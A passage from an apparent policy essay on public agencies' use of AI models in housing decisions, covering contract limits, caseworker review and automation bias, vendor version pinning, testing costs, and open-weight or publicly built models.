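Caputo also concedes that the proposal could fail because of its cost. It depends on agencies reusing the same audits across many decisions. If auditing costs rise in step with model complexity, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

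### What no contract can cure

A vendor can't give an agency a power that the legislature withheld, so only the legislature can cure this defect. If a housing statute requires an official to choose the recipients, a contract that lets a model issue refusals is no defence, however well the model performs.

A contract also cannot make an official think about a case. It can require a screen that shows both applicants' files and a box for reasons, but a caseworker can still paste the same sentence into every box. Staff may also check the wrong cases. Mulligan and Bamberger describe research in which radiologists carefully examined mammograms that software had marked as suspicious but rarely those it had marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers the software had missed. Housing caseworkers could make the same mistake by checking only the applicants the model recommends. The agency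 should therefore give them a random sample of low-ranked files to review. Caputo also suggests monitoring how often officials override the model.

Contract terms cannot make a forbidden criterion lawful. If DOGE had used one fixed version of ChatGPT, kept full logs and audited every answer, the government would still have cancelled humanities grants because of their viewpoint. Good terms might even have made this worse by helping the model apply the unlawful test more consistently.

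Contracts also don't cover AI tools that an agency never formally purchased, and Open Contracting Partnership (2025) reports that public servants use such tools. If a caseworker pastes A's file into a personal chatbot account, none of the protections the agency negotiated apply, so the agency needs staff rules and an approved tool that people are willing to use.

### When the vendor refuses

A vendor with millions of customers has little reason to keep an old model running for one housing authority. In an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Giulia Cusenza blames the weakness of US state contracts partly on agencies' limited bargaining power, lack of information and reliance on generic templates. One remedy she suggests is collective purchasing. A group of agencies can share the cost of lawyers and auditors, and the vendor has more to lose by refusing their terms.

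Collective purchasing can also spread a bad contract. More than four in five contracts in Kim and Kesari's larger set came through one joint buying programme, NASPO ValuePoint. If the state that negotiates the contract leaves out version pinning, every state that adopts it has the same gap.

An agency that can't get every term it wants should negotiate for what it can't do itself. It can write its own criteria, keep its own logs and test the model without much help, but it can't keep a vendor's old version running or find out about an update in advance. Version pinning and advance notice are therefore more useful to it than another document about training. If the vendor refuses even those, the agency can still use the model for tasks that staff can easily check, such as finding the date on an eviction notice, and leave the scoring to caseworkers.

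Testing need not cost much for a large programme. At a hypothetical five cents a request, running 1,000 files five times on two versions would cost $500. If an official spent 45 minutes on each of the 38 changed cases, the review would take about 29 hours. But a town with 60 applicants a year doesn't have 1,000 recent cases, and a 1% limit on 60 cases is less than one person. The town could use invented test files, or share real ones with other authorities that follow the same policy if data protection law allows it.

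### Open-weight and publicly built models

An agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can rerun an old case for an appeal and test the model without asking permission. Renting the same model from a hosting company doesn't give it this control. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, for example, lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models among those the data platform planned to withdraw.

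Running a model in-house requires suitable computers and staff who can maintain and secure them. It may also mean accepting a weaker model, like the small ones in the St. Louis study. US agencies may also have fewer models to choose from, because GSA's June draft excluded models from developers under the influence of an adversary government, which could rule out Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

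The agency's copy also keeps any preferences from the developer's tuning. The agency can tune the copy further, but then has to test and justify the changes itself.

Caputo argues that governments may need to build their own models for core functions, especially where rights, welfare and democracy are at stake. A public developer could publish its tuning instructions, invite objections and answer to elected officials. Public development would also remove the commercial interests and trade secrets that make vendors hard to supervise. But a public model could still have hidden preferences, and public ownership doesn't guarantee quality, as Idaho's care-budget formula showed. A public model would need the same written criteria and replay tests as a commercial one, although an agency could probably get the developer's help more easily.
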